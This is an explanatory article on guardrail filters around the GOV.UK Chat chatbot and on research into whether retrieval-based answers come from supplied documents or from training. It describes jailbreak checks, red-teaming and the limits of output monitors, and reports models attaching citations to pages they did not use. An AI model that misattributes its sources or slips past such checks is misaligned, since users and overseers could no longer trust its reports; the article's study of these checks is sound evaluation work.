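# Guardrail Layers Around Chatbots: Input and Output Filters, and Whether They Limit What a Model Draws On

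## How a question passes through a guarded chatbot

A guardrail layer is software around a language model that checks, blocks or rewrites what goes in and what comes out, without changing the model. The model is a program that writes text a fragment at a time. Its developer trains it on a very large body of text, which sets its weights, the billions of numbers that determine what it writes. Its training knowledge is whatever it can state from its weights alone. Organisations that use chatbots to answer questions about their own documents usually put a guardrail layer around the model, and they often tell users that the chatbot answers only from those documents.

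The UK's Government Digital Service (GDS) has published an unusual amount about how one such chatbot, GOV.UK Chat, works. It answers questions about tax, benefits, driving and other public business using the guidance on GOV.UK, the government's website. GDS built a first prototype in July 2023, ran two public pilots, and opened the service to everyone with the GOV.UK app in spring 2026. The fullest description is *GOV.UK Chat*, an October 2025 transparency record from the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology (DSIT), which GDS is part of. It covers the version in the second pilot, which ran on Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4 model. GDS has kept changing the system since, so parts of the record may be out of date.

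Around the launch, someone testing the service asked what would happen to a person's tax-free childcare if their income rose from £99,000 to £100,000. The Times reported the exchange, and Public Sector Network's *AI is exposing the organisation* relays it. The internal log is not public, but GDS's documentation is detailed enough to trace a similar question through the system.

### Before the model writes anything

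First, ordinary software, without AI, compares the message with a set of regular expressions, which are patterns of characters. Text with an @ in the middle and no spaces counts as an email address, and sixteen digits in a row count as a payment card number. If anything matches, the system rejects the question and tells the user why. The childcare question contains two sums of money and no contact details, so it goes through.

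This is an input filter, which checks the user's message before the model answers it. Pattern matching is quick and predictable, but it catches only data with a fixed format, so it would miss a description of somebody's illness. DSIT accepts that some personal data will get past this filter and expects a later check on the answer to catch it.

*GOV.UK Chat Guardrails*, by GDS's developers, describes another input filter. A separate call to a language model checks the question for jailbreaks, which are attempts to trick a model into producing what its operator has ruled out, and returns a pass or a fail.

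A question router, also run by a language model, then decides what sort of reply the message needs. GDS's *Developing GOV.UK Chat* (2026) describes how the model picks from a predefined set of response strategies, including one for greetings, one for requests for advice, and one for questions that GOV.UK content can answer. Some questions don't fit neatly into one category. The government's launch press release, *Millions to get faster, easier access to government support*, lists "What is Pension Credit and would I get it?" as a typical question. Published guidance answers the first half, but the second half depends on who is asking. The childcare question is difficult for the same reason, because the rule depends on "adjusted net income", which can differ from salary. After the first pilot, GDS gave the chatbot the ability to ask a clarifying question when a message is ambiguous, but in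 the exchange that The Times reported, it answered without asking one.

The next step is retrieval, in which the system finds passages relevant to the question and adds them to the model's input. GDS does most of this work in advance. It removes types of document that are likely to contain personal data or don't suit a chatbot, which leaves roughly 100,000 of GOV.UK's more than 700,000 pages. Its software then splits those pages by heading into about 700,000 chunks. Amazon's Titan, an embedding model, turns each chunk into a long list of numbers, so that passages with similar meanings get similar lists. When a question arrives, Titan converts it in the same way, and the system fetches the chunks whose numbers are closest to the question's. The system then reorders the chunks by type of document, so that current guidance comes ahead of less useful material.

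For the childcare question, the best matches should be sections on who can get tax-free childcare. But the one sentence that matters, the income limit, may not be in a chunk that the search ranks highly. In that case, the model writes its answer without that sentence in its input.

### Writing the answer and checking it

The system now assembles a single block of text for the model. It starts with the system prompt, which contains the operator's standing instructions. In GOV.UK Chat, these instructions tell the model to base its answers only on GOV.UK guidance and to write in GOV.UK style. DSIT adds in the transparency record that the system asks the model to ignore its previous training data. The retrieved chunks come after the instructions, each with a description of its page and the headings above it. The block also contains the user's message and earlier messages from the same chat that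 help the model interpret it. The model then writes a reply. Engineers call this combination of retrieval and answer writing retrieval-augmented generation, or RAG.

The instruction to use only the guidance reaches the model as text in its input, like everything else, and no separate setting enforces it. The model computes each fragment of the answer from the whole input and from its weights, which GDS's prompt does not change. How well such an instruction works varies and has to be tested by experiment.

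In July 2024, GDS developers added an output filter, which checks the model's answer before the user sees it. According to their decision record, *Output guardrails* (2024), they added it because they did not believe that rewording the prompt could fix a number of problems exposed by red-teamers, who attack a system on purpose to find its faults.

The developers considered three designs. A separate model call for each rule would have been flexible and easy to inspect, but slow and expensive. A fine-tuned model (one trained further on examples of good and bad answers) was expected to be accurate but needed a large training set. They chose the cheapest design to run, a single call to OpenAI's GPT-4o with all the rules in one prompt, and accepted the risk that a complicated prompt might fail. They report that the pilot results were close.

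They worried most about false blocks, in which a filter stops an acceptable question or answer. They were less concerned about misses, in which a filter lets an unacceptable one through, and called these "acceptable in a closed pilot". That judgement suited a small trial in 2024 but would be harder to defend in a service open to the public. GDS has since worked on both layers of filter with red teams, lawyers and the government's AI Security Institute.

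The output filter still works much the same way. A language model checks the finished answer against a numbered list of rules and reports any rules the answer breaks. The developers' examples of what it looks for are personal data, advice on anything illegal and political rhetoric. DSIT's record mentions language, tone, quality and any drift into giving advice. None of these checks compares the answer with the retrieved chunks. The full list of rules is in a private repository, so GDS may well run such a comparison without having described it. GDS does describe a test of "groundedness", whether responses strictly follow the retrieved content, which it applies when it evaluates new versions of the system.

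An answer that passes goes to the user with links to GOV.UK pages. GDS's *How we're designing GOV.UK Chat* (2024) presents these links as a way for people to fact-check an answer before acting on it, and reports that researchers saw users follow them. GDS has the model cite the content it uses, so a link leads to a page that the model listed as a source, but it does not establish that each sentence of the answer came from that page.

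In reply to the childcare question, GOV.UK Chat reportedly said that the person would stay eligible because the scheme had no upper income limit affecting them at that level. In fact, eligibility ends when expected adjusted net income goes over £100,000, so somebody at exactly £100,000 might still qualify, but a little savings income on top could make them ineligible. The filter's published rules gave no ground for stopping the answer, because it contained no personal data, no politics and nothing illegal. A reader also couldn't tell from the answer what had caused the error. Retrieval may have missed the relevant chunk, the model may have misread it, or the claim that there was no limit may have come from training knowledge.

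### The same parts in a general toolkit

GDS wrote its own checks, but the arrangement is common. The chip maker NVIDIA publishes an open-source toolkit, NeMo Guardrails, for putting such checks around any language model. Rebedea, Dinu and colleagues (2023), in *NeMo Guardrails*, describe it as a proxy between the user and the model that applies the developer's rules to messages in both directions. NVIDIA calls these checks rails. Its current documentation, *Guardrail Types*, lists five types, most of which have a rough counterpart in GOV.UK Chat.

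| Rail | What it reads | What it can stop or change | Nearest part of GOV.UK Chat |
|---|---|---|---|
| Input | The user's message, before the model call | Reject a jailbreak or an off-topic message; mask personal data | Pattern matching; jailbreak check |
| Retrieval | The passages that the search returned | Drop passages that are untrusted or unsuitable | Removal of document types, done before any search |
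| Dialog | The conversation so far | Steer it down a path the developer has laid out | Question router |
| Execution | Calls to outside tools, with their arguments and results | Block a call or reject its result | None: the service takes no actions for users |
| Output | The model's answer | Block it, edit it or remove parts of it | Second model call |

Dialog rails are the least obvious of these. In the 2023 version, a language model first writes a short description of what the user wants. The toolkit then compares that description with conversations the developer has scripted. For example, if the developer has scripted a polite refusal for political questions, a user who asks one gets that refusal when the toolkit finds the match. If nothing matches, the language model generates the next step, so the rail's reliability depends on how complete the script is.

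One output check, the toolkit's fact-checking rail, applies directly to answers from documents. A language model receives the retrieved evidence and the chatbot's answer, and judges, yes or no, whether the evidence supports the answer. This kind of output filter is a groundedness checker. Its prompt includes an instruction to use only the evidence and "not rely on external knowledge". So the checking model, like the chatbot, has knowledge from training and an instruction to leave it aside. In a test on question-and-answer pairs, half of which researchers had altered so that the evidence no longer supported them, the rail judged about 80% correctly. The test used models that are now very old.

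Each rail in the table reads text and passes it on, changes it or withholds it. An input rail can keep a question from reaching the model, a retrieval rail can change the material the model is given, and an output rail can keep an answer from reaching the user. None of them removes anything from the model itself. Rebedea and colleagues also make this distinction, separating "programmable" rails, which a developer adds while the system runs, from "embedded" rails, which the model's maker builds in through training. They see an advantage in programmable rails because they work with different models and leave the model unchanged, but advise against relying on them alone, especially for safety.

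The same holds for GOV.UK Chat. DSIT states in the record that GDS does not train the Claude models. The model that writes about childcare retains what it learned in Anthropic's training, which may include old versions of the rules, newspaper articles about them and forum posts by confused parents. It may also include official material that GDS chose to leave out. According to Tax Adviser's *The new GOV.UK chatbot*, the service does not use the internal manuals of HMRC, the tax authority, many of which anyone can read online. Leaving a manual out of the search index keeps it out of the supplied documents, but the model may still draw on parts of it if it was in the training data.

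### What the pilots measured

GDS's *5 things we learned testing GOV.UK Chat* (2026) reports the results of both pilots. In the first, 10,136 people put 23,838 questions to a web version. In the second, 641 people asked 2,670 questions in the app over four weeks. Accuracy rose from 76% in the earliest benchmark to 90% across all topics. The chatbot answered 88% of the questions that government guidance covers.

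Subject experts and automated tools judged the answers, and counted an answer as accurate only if it met all the standards of published GOV.UK content. Many of the failures were answers that dealt with only part of a question, much as the childcare answer did. GDS credits the improvement to its data scientists and to better underlying models but gives no breakdown, so the figures don't measure how much the filters or any other part contributed. They also don't show whether the model took a correct sentence from a chunk or remembered it, because both score as correct.

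GDS says its guardrails prevented all 508 jailbreak attempts across the two pilots. That is a good result, but it depends on GDS having recognised every attempt, and members of the public in a pilot probably try less hard than a determined attacker. In *GOV.UK Chat* (2024), a post about jailbreaking, GDS said that it had already seen the problem in internal testing and that it "remains a possibility". The AI Security Institute later found the system resilient overall, but likewise pointed out that nobody can guarantee every attempt will fail.

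The checks also add time. An answer took 10.7 seconds on average, and users were happier when GDS simulated faster ones. Showing the answer while the model is still writing it would shorten the wait, but some of the guardrails would have to be redesigned because they need the complete answer to judge it.

There is less evidence from after the release. GDS made the chatbot available without publicity on 26 March 2026 and launched it officially on 14 May. By then, more than 7,800 people had asked over 15,000 questions. GDS's *Answers in seconds, 24/7* (2026) reports that performance matched the recent pilot but gives no new figure. Posts in July and August give no accuracy figure either.

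The Low Incomes Tax Reform Group's *New GOV.UK chatbot* reports accuracy on tax questions below the official 90%, based on the group's own test with a much smaller sample. Both results could be right, since tax may be harder than the average topic. In one case, the group found that the chatbot's answer mentioned an income threshold and linked to the right guidance, but only after an opening line that a hurried reader could take as the whole answer.

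### "Exclusively drawn"

The government has described the chatbot's sources in nearly the same words for months. In a written answer to the House of Lords on 9 March 2026, published in Parallel Parliament's *Artificial Intelligence* (2026), Baroness Lloyd of Effra said for the government that the answers are "exclusively drawn from guidance published on the GOV.UK website". GDS's *GOV.UK app* (2026), a post from July, uses the claim as a selling point: "Unlike commercial AI tools, answers are drawn only from official GOV.UK content". GDS's *Designing GOV.UK Chat for the GOV.UK app* (2026), from August, uses the phrase "based exclusively on GOV.UK guidance" a few paragraphs after mentioning the "small, unavoidable risk of inaccuracy".

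When GDS tested early designs of GOV.UK Chat, some users believed that the answers could not be wrong because the information came from GOV.UK. In response, the team explained to new users how training data is used and that a model can hallucinate, or state something false as fact. Yet the help page, *About GOV.UK Chat* (2025), still warns that AI tools can hallucinate and then assures readers that this one "only uses GOV.UK guidance to answer questions".

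The claim is accurate about what the system looks up, since GDS gives the model only GOV.UK pages, but it overstates how far the design alone can control what goes into an answer. According to DSIT's own record, the system asks the model to ignore its training data, which would be pointless if GOV.UK guidance were all the model had. GDS has reported how often the answers are accurate, but this doesn't measure how often they draw on the model's training, because an answer can agree fully with the guidance without having come from it. How far, then, do retrieval, an instruction and a pair of filters keep a model to the documents it has been given?

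## Supported by the documents, or drawn from them

"Keeping to the documents" could mean that an answer agrees with them or that it came from them, and organisations often test for a different meaning from the one they promised. Three definitions distinguish these meanings.

An answer is correct if what it states is true. It is supported if its claims follow from the supplied documents, meaning the passages the system gives the model for that question. It is dependent if changing the content of those documents would have changed the answer. Checking correctness requires some knowledge of the world, while checking support requires only the answer and the documents. Dependence concerns how the model produced the answer, so nobody can establish it just by reading the text. An answer may contain both supported and unsupported sentences, so researchers usually judge one claim at a time.

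Rashkin, Nikolaev and colleagues (2021), in *Measuring Attribution in Natural Language Generation Models*, gave human judges a framework for deciding whether a source supports a statement. Worledge, Shen and colleagues (2023), in *Unifying Corroborative and Contributive Attributions in Large Language Models*, restate the basic test as whether a person would accept the sentence "According to P, s", where P is the source and s is the statement. Today the judge is often a language model. In *Copying Is Not Grounding* (2026), the prompt tells the judge to reject a statement that "adds any detail the document does not contain—even a plausible one".

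*Correctness is not Faithfulness in RAG Attributions* (Wallat, Heuss and colleagues, 2024) calls a citation faithful only if the cited document was among those supplied, supports the statement, and had a causal effect on it. A supplied document can support a statement without having had any effect on it.

Correctness scores can hide whether a model drew an answer from the documents or recalled it from training. *Retrieval-Augmented Generation in the Agentic Era* (2026), a survey, notes that the usual benchmarks for newer retrieval systems use public text older than the models being tested, so part of every score reflects recall. *ProvenAI* (2026) avoids this by scoring separately whether an answer is right, whether its citations match the expected sources, and whether removing a document changes the answer or its citations.

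### An invented example: the parking permit

Suppose a council runs a chatbot over its web pages. A resident's parking permit costs £52 a year, up from £45 some years ago, and somebody asks the chatbot for the price.

Most often, the council's page gives £52, the model's training data also contained that figure, and the model answers £52. The answer is correct and supported, but its wording doesn't show whether it depends on the page. To find out, the council's developers could change the price to £61 in the copy of the page that the model receives, and ask again. If the model now answers £61, it was following the page, but if it still answers £52, the figure came from training.

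The search might also miss the page with the price, and the model might answer £52 anyway. The resident gets the right price, but the supplied documents don't support it. The answer doesn't depend on them either, because they contain no price to change and the model would give the same answer without them. Adding a price might change the answer, but that would test how the model treats a document it didn't have when it answered.

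The resident gets the wrong price when the page lists £52 but the model answers £45, which it learned from an old copy of the page. This is a knowledge conflict, in which the supplied documents and the training knowledge give different answers. The model's answer is incorrect and unsupported, and it would stay the same if the page were changed to £61. If the council had cut the price to £45 but forgotten to update the page, the answer would be correct but still unsupported.

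Another resident asks about a permit for a van. The page lists a price of £52 per vehicle and doesn't mention vans. The model answers £52, and would answer £61 if the page listed that price instead. It took the price from the page but used its training to treat a van as a vehicle.

| What the page gives | What training contributes | Answer | Correct | Supported | Dependent |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
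| £52 | £52 | £52 | Yes | Yes | Unknown until someone alters the page |
| No price | £52 | £52 | Yes | No | No |
| £52 | £45 | £45 | No | No | No |
| £52 per vehicle | A van is a vehicle | £52 | Yes | Yes | Yes |

An answer can also be supported by the documents and drawn from them, but false. In *Cited but Unused*, Abbas, Zia and Windridge (2026) changed a date in a set of passages about the iPhone and asked a model when Apple made the first one. The model answered June 29, 1967, repeating the documents' forty-year error. This is the behavior operators request when they tell a model to use only the documents.

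### What a ban on training knowledge can cover

The van example shows why a total ban on training knowledge is incoherent. A model learns in training what words mean, how sentences work and what a price is, and it can't read a document without this knowledge. If the model could literally obey GOV.UK Chat's instruction to ignore previous training data, it would be unable to understand the guidance.

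Judges deciding whether a source supports an answer also rely on background knowledge, even when their instructions forbid it. Worledge and colleagues note that people and automated judges may bring different background knowledge to the same source. Two careful judges could therefore disagree about whether the source supports the answer.

An operator can coherently demand only that the factual claims in the answer come from the supplied documents. The model may still use its training to understand the question, read the documents and write the reply. The boundary is blurry in places. If the council's page states that permits run for the tax year, a model might tell a resident that theirs expires on 5 April, a date that isn't on the page. Many British readers would consider that part of reading the page, but a strict judge would reject it as an added detail. The council could avoid the dispute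 by putting the date on the page.

### Testing where a claim came from

The way to test whether an answer depends on the documents is to ask the question again with the documents altered or removed, and compare the answers.

Abbas and colleagues altered the retrieved passages to test whether a model's claims came from them or from memory. They took questions where the same number, usually a year, appeared in both the model's answer and the passages, replaced it throughout the passages with a false one, and asked again. If the model gave the false number, they counted the claim as coming from the passages, and if it repeated the original, they counted it as coming from memory. They discarded unclear results, around a fifth of the total. In an early version they forgot to change the passages' titles, so a model could still read the original year there. Fixing this reduced the rate of claims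 counted as coming from memory for one model from 18.7% to 8.2%.

After the fix, between 1.2% and 15.7% of the claims came from memory, depending on the model. Within one family of models, the rate rose with size, from 1.2% for the smallest to 13.3% for the largest. All six models were small by current standards, with at most about 15 billion weights, so the figures are weak evidence of the rate in the models organisations now deploy.

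The rate also depends on how far the false number is from the true one. One of the larger models kept the original date 8.5% of the time when the researchers moved it by two to five years, and 17.6% of the time when they moved it by more than a century. If a model receives a page pricing a parking permit at £6,100 and still answers £52, it may have read the page correctly and treated the price as a mistake. Abbas and colleagues accept that their test partly measures this kind of resistance, and regard the smallest changes as the fairest test. Their largest Qwen model often reported the false number but disputed it. Given passages that dated the last season of *Jersey Shore* to 2029, it repeated the date and added that this could be an error.

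Removing the documents is simpler, but it tests only whether the model can answer without them. If the council's developers take the page away and the model still answers £52, they learn that it didn't need the page, but it may still have copied the price from the page when it had it. Abbas and colleagues explain that removal takes away the support for every possible answer at once, whereas alteration makes the model choose between two. Removal can also mislead when a second page repeats the price, because taking away one copy changes nothing. Jain and Vedam (2026), in *CUE-R*, also alter individual items of evidence, to measure how useful each one is to the answer.

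Developers with access to a model's probabilities can make a finer comparison, between p(answer | question, documents), the probability the model gives an answer when it has the documents, and p(answer | question), the probability without them. In the invented example, if the model gives "£52" a probability of 0.95 with the page and 0.02 without it, the page has made that answer almost fifty times as likely, and it's reasonable to credit the page. If the probabilities are 0.95 and 0.90, the page has added very little. *RePCS* (2025) applies this idea by comparing the model's probabilities over possible words with and without the retrieved passages. It reduces the difference to a single score and flags the answer as memorised if the score is low.

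But a low score does not show that the model answered from memory. A model that would have answered £52 without the page may still be following the page, and would then switch to £61 if the page changed. This is common. Abbas and colleagues found 220 claims that one model could produce without any passages, and in 191 of them it still followed the altered passage. They conclude that comparing probabilities measures what a model knew rather than what it used, which is what matters.

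Their own detector, which makes this comparison at the disputed number, was among the best of the ten methods they tried. It averaged 0.79 on a scale where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. But claims from memory were so rare that even at its best, more than half of its flags were wrong.

### Why reading the answer is not enough

Most groundedness checkers, including NVIDIA's fact-checking rail, don't run any of these tests. They receive some text and return a verdict. There is a simple argument that no filter of this kind, however good, can force an answer to depend on the documents.

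Two chatbots can receive the same question and the same council page and write the same sentence, even though one reads £52 off the page and the other ignores the page and recalls £52 from training. A filter that receives only the question, the supplied documents and the answer gets identical input in both cases, so it has no basis for treating them differently. (A filter with some randomness might give different verdicts, but the odds of each verdict would be the same.) The filter therefore can't reliably block the answer from training without also blocking the one from the page.

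The argument depends on the claim that a model can produce the same text from a document or from what it already knew, which is hard to dispute. Wallat and colleagues give the example of a model that answers "Berlin" when asked for Germany's capital and cites a document that names Berlin. The output is the same whether the model used the document or only looked for one to match an answer it already had. *How Do LLMs Cite?* (van Dort and Heuss, 2026) makes the same point in general terms and concludes that researchers have to look inside the model. By contrast, Worledge and colleagues observe that the sources supporting a text would be the same if another model had written it.

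A filter could still rely on probabilities. If a particular model tends to recall famous dates from memory, for example, the filter might flag its answers about them. In the experiments by Abbas and colleagues, 13.2% of the claims that one model could produce unaided came from memory, against 2.9% of the rest. But a filter that blocked every claim in the first group would be wrong about 87% of the time.

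The argument also doesn't apply to a filter that uses more information than the text. Some detectors read a model's internal activity while it writes. A filter could also run the model again with an altered page, as the council's developers did with £61. Rerunning the model requires generating another full answer for each claim and would make the user wait longer, so it suits testing before release better than live use. It would work with any commercial model, since it needs only the text of the replies.

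A more awkward objection is that the operator may not care where an answer came from. If the page gives £52 and the chatbot answers £52, the resident has the right information and the council has no complaint. A perfect check for support would stop the £45 answer and let the £52 answer through, wherever it came from. That would be enough for an organisation that promises only that its answers agree with its documents.

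Dependence matters more when the check is imperfect or the documents change. If the council raises the price to £61, a chatbot that reads the page will give the new price the same day, while one that recalls £52 will keep giving £52, and only the filter can stop that answer from reaching the resident. Before the change, the two chatbots would have scored the same on every test of correctness and support. Dependence also affects what an organisation can honestly tell people. "Our answers agree with our guidance" is a claim about support, which a filter can help make true, whereas saying the answers are "exclusively drawn from" the guidance is a claim about dependence.

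### Citations to pages that the model did not use

In many systems the model writes the citation along with the answer, so a citation doesn't establish that the answer came from the cited page. The model can take an answer from its training and attach a page that supports it, which Wallat and colleagues call post-rationalisation.

In 2024 they tested for it in Command R+, a Cohere model trained specifically to answer from documents with citations. They took a short phrase from one of the model's answers, added it to the end of a different document, and ran the question again. The phrase alone was not evidence for anything, so a model that cited documents for their content should have ignored it. The model cited the altered document 12% of the time when it was chosen at random, and 57% of the time when it was relevant but previously uncited. They tested only one model and presented the results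 as preliminary.

Khan and Bhuyan (2026), in *Attributable Post-Rationalization in RAG Citations*, repeated the experiment on a smaller open model and added a run without the pasted words, which the original lacked. They also counted every claim, including those where the model didn't repeat the phrase. Their rates for relevant but uncited documents were much lower, between 9% and 15% on three sets of questions about Wikipedia and 2.9% on a set drawn from other web pages. In one case, the model correctly named Heath Ledger as the Joker in *The Dark Knight* and cited an article about the actor. When the researchers pasted "Heath Ledger plays the" into a plot summary of a Batman cartoon, the model gave the same answer but cited the summary.

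That is a poor citation, but it doesn't show that the answer came from memory. The article about Ledger was still in the model's input, and the model may have taken the name from there both times. Khan and Bhuyan also acknowledge a more charitable reading, that a model told to answer from the passages can reasonably cite one that now contains the words. The experiment is better evidence that a citation is easy to shift from one passage to another than that answers come from the wrong source.

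They also tested three models that other researchers had trained from the same original model to search for information, by rewarding correct answers. Two cited no more faithfully than the original, and the third did slightly worse. This isn't surprising, since the training didn't reward a model for citing the page it had used.

The alteration test gives more direct evidence about answers from memory. The four larger models that Abbas and colleagues tested attached a citation to 89% to 100% of their claims from memory, about the same share as for claims from the passages. When asked when the Seljuk Empire began, one model answered 1037 and cited two passages, although the researchers had changed the date in the passages to 1866.

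Abbas and colleagues ran standard support checkers over these claims, and the checkers did no better than guessing at which ones came from memory. This failure reflects the small checking models they used more than a limit of support checking itself. They had altered the passages so that the answers from memory contradicted them, and a competent checker should have noticed. They take the result as proof that such checks are inherently unable to detect the problem, because a model answering from memory picks a citation that agrees with it. That is true when the passage and the memory agree, but it follows from how support checkers work, and this experiment doesn't quite show it.

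van Dort and Heuss looked for the cause inside one of the same models, Llama-3.1-8B. They ran each question with a document that contained the answer and again with an irrelevant one, then copied internal values from one run into the other to see which of them affected the citation. The decision to cite relied heavily on whether the name in the question also appeared in the document. The values at the point where the model wrote its answer were not among the most decisive. In this model, at least on simple questions with one-fact answers, the citation can come from a process that runs alongside the writing of the answer and has little to do with it.

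Such a citation can still be useful. A resident who follows the link and finds £52 on the council's page has confirmed the price, even if the model never used the page. Abbas and colleagues therefore go too far when they argue that a passage which agrees with a claim but didn't produce it cannot confirm it. The resident still doesn't learn where the chatbot got the price.

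## How a model weighs documents against its training

If the council's page gives £52 for a permit and the model learned £45 in training, both prices affect the calculation of the answer, and the model usually gives the price with the higher score.

### How the next word gets its score

The model splits its input into tokens, which are words or parts of words, and turns each token into a long list of numbers. These lists pass through a stack of layers, each of which adjusts the numbers. After the last layer, the model uses the list for the most recent token to predict the next token.

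Each layer of the model has two parts. The first, attention, brings in information from earlier tokens. If the model has just written "A resident's permit costs £", attention can give weight to the place on the council's page where a price follows similar words, and copy information about that price forward. The second part, the feed-forward network, processes each token separately. It takes the token's list of numbers, as updated by attention, and adds associations from training, such as a link between this council's permits and £45.

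Lou, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *Which Knowledge Should LLMs Trust?*, write the arithmetic of one layer like this:

h̃ = h + Attn(h₁, …, hᵢ)

h′ = h̃ + MLP(h̃)

Here h is the current token's list as it enters the layer, h₁ to hᵢ are the lists for all the tokens so far, and MLP is the feed-forward layer. The result, h′, goes on to the next layer. Both parts add to the same running total, so the final total mixes contributions from the page and from training, with no label to tell them apart.

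The model then compares this total with every token in its vocabulary to give each token a score, and a function called softmax converts the scores into probabilities. Softmax raises the number e, about 2.7, to the power of each score and divides each result by the sum of all the results. A token that scores one point higher than another is therefore about 2.7 times as likely, and one that scores three points higher is about twenty times as likely.

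As a rough guide, attention brings in information from documents, and feed-forward layers supply what the model learned in training. These roles overlap, because training also sets the weights that attention uses, and the feed-forward layer works on whatever attention has just added. Attention consists of many units called heads, and researchers have found some that mostly help the model recall trained facts and others that mostly carry information from documents. *Memory vs. Context?* (2026) describes work by Li and colleagues in which heads switched roles when the conflict between document and training changed slightly. Disabling a few heads that recall trained facts is therefore not a dependable way to make a model follow its documents.

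Some evidence suggests that a model uses partly separate routes to answer from a passage and from its training. In *What LLMs Do in the Shadows* (2026), researchers scrambled part of the running total in four adjacent layers of Qwen3-8B, a small open model. On one set of passages that contradicted its training, the model had favoured the passage's answer on 88% of questions, and this fell to 37%. Its ability to answer from training, without a passage, hardly changed. But on a second set of contradictory passages, the share fell only from 98% to 85%, so the routes don't separate cleanly.

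### When each source wins

For simplicity, this example assumes that £45 and £52 are single tokens and the only two candidates. The score of answer y to question q is s(y | q) without documents and s(y | q, D) with documents D. In these invented figures, the page always adds five points to £52. The figures otherwise differ only in how strongly training favours £45.

| Case | Score of £45 | Score of £52 | Probability of £52 |
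|---|---|---|---|
| Old price weakly learned, no page | 6 | 3 | 5% |
| Old price weakly learned, with the page | 6 | 8 | 88% |
| Old price strongly learned, no page | 9 | 3 | 0.2% |
| Old price strongly learned, with the page | 9 | 8 | 27% |

The page has the same effect on the scores in both cases, but it makes the new price the more likely answer only when the model learned the old price weakly. When the model learned the old price strongly, it still answers £45 about three times in four, and a system that always chooses the most likely token would answer £45 every time. In a real model, the page may also lower the score of £45, and its effect depends on the rest of the input.

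*On the Fundamental Limits of LLMs at Scale* (Mohsin, Umer and colleagues, 2025) uses a single weight, λ, between 0 and 1, to balance a model's training against the documents it is given. Each answer's combined score is λ × s(y | q) + (1 − λ) × s(y | q, D), where s(y | q) is the score for answer y given only the question q, and s(y | q, D) is its score when the documents D are included. The model gives the answer with the highest combined score. In the example of the weakly learned price, £45 scores 6 whatever the weight and £52 scores 8 − 5λ, so the model gives the page's price of £52 as long as λ is below 0.4.

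This is a convenient way to summarise experiments, for example by saying that λ is higher for familiar facts. Taken literally, though, it counts training twice, because the score with the page already includes what training contributed. A deployed model also never computes the score without the page, and it has no setting for λ.

*Seeing through the Conflict* (Ye, Chen and colleagues, 2026) writes the probability of an answer y to a question q as p(y | q, c; θ), where c is the supplied documents and θ is the model's weights. An operator who adds, removes or corrects a page changes c but not θ. Retrieval can therefore outweigh training knowledge but can't remove it from the calculation.

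### Early experiments that seemed to disagree

In *Entity-Based Knowledge Conflicts in Question Answering*, Longpre, Perisetla and colleagues (2021) took passages that contained the answer to a question, replaced the answer with a different name or number, and recorded whether the model gave the original answer or the substitute. Their memorisation ratio is the number of original answers divided by the total number of original and substitute answers. *Three Regimes of Context-Parametric Conflict* (Jeripity Venkata, 2026) reports that models in the 2021 study followed their training about 47% of the time.

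The model relied on memory more often for dates and numbers than for names. When the researchers replaced a number in the passage with text that plainly made no sense there, the model still gave the original answer at least 83% of the time. It also relied on memory much more for questions that resembled its training questions, so the results partly reflect how researchers built question-answering models in 2021.

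*Context versus Prior Knowledge in Language Models* (2024) points out that a low ratio is ambiguous, because the model may have trusted the passage or may never have known the original answer.

Two later studies found that models followed documents far more often. *Rich Knowledge Sources Bring Complex Knowledge Conflicts* (Chen, Zhang and Choi, 2022) tested a model trained to read many passages at once. Its memorisation ratio was below 3.6% on one set of questions and 8.5% on another. Xie and colleagues (2023) replaced the crude swaps with fluent passages supporting the wrong answer, and models followed these passages about 96% of the time.

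Jeripity Venkata attributes the gap between 47% and 96% to the quality of the passages. After a name is swapped, the rest of the passage can still describe the original person, and this inconsistency, which a fluent passage doesn't have, can make the model less likely to rely on it. The explanation is plausible, but the 2021 and 2023 studies also used different generations of model, and Jeripity Venkata didn't test fluent and swapped passages side by side.

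ClashEval, a 2024 benchmark, covered cases where the model was right and the document wrong, as well as the reverse. Mohsin and colleagues cite it as finding that models rely on training for well-known facts and follow documents when they are less confident.

### How well the model knows the fact

Newer models defer to a document more than the 2021 results suggest, at least in a simple test. Jeripity Venkata gave five models 450 questions, mostly about films, books and other creative works, and divided the questions into three groups by how many people view the subject's Wikipedia page. Each model answered first with no added text, and then again after reading a single false sentence, such as one naming the wrong director of a film. In a third run, the conversation included the model's own earlier answer, followed by the false sentence, which was presented as a "new source".

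| Model | Correct with no document | False sentence only: little-known facts | False sentence only: well-known facts | After its own answer: little-known facts | After its own answer: well-known facts |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 52% | 100% | 99% | 95% | 72% |
| GPT-5.5 | 62% | 99% | 99% | 95% | 71% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 46% | 97% | 97% | 96% | 95% |
| DeepSeek V3 | 40% | 97% | 94% | 64% | 43% |
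| Llama 4 Maverick | 49% | 95% | 72% | 85% | 54% |

The last four columns show how often the model adopted the false answer. The models answered only 40% to 62% of the questions correctly unaided, so in many cases they had no correct knowledge to override. The well-known facts are therefore the better test, and on those, four of the five models still adopted the false answer at least 94% of the time when given a single false sentence.

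Once a model had answered, fame made a large difference for every model except Gemini. DeepSeek's low figures may be misleading, because about a quarter of its replies in that run gave neither answer. In a separate run, the researcher put the earlier answer in the user's message ("You said…") instead of in the model's own turn. This barely affected GPT-5.5, which still followed the false sentence 98% of the time.

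This matters for a chatbot that keeps earlier messages in its input, as GOV.UK Chat does. If it answers £45 from training and a later search finds the page with £52, the input then contains its own earlier answer as well as the page. A test that asks each question in a fresh conversation would miss the effect.

Besides fame, a model's certainty affects whether it follows the text it is given. When Llama's unaided answer was wrong, it followed the false sentence 83% of the time in the "You said" run, compared with 57% when that answer was right. Jeripity Venkata had expected models to keep wrong answers more often than right ones, but found the reverse. Lou and colleagues saw a similar pattern in a smaller Llama model, which kept its trained answer on 43% of easy questions and 12% of hard ones.

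These experiments mostly concern facts that don't change, like who directed a film. A model may have learned several versions of facts that do, such as prices, deadlines and income limits. Earlier work by Marjanović and colleagues, which included changeable facts, found that a fact's changeability predicted a model's resistance to a document better than fame did. Results for unchanging facts may therefore be a poor guide to how often a chatbot repeats outdated information, such as last year's parking charge.

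### How the document looks

A model is more likely to reject a document that seems absurd. Some of the false sentences that Llama rejected named an Assyrian king from about 1800 BCE as the father of the US senator Rand Paul, and a man who died in 1954 as a director of *Breaking Bad*. Most of the other false sentences it rejected were about facts it had answered correctly without the document.

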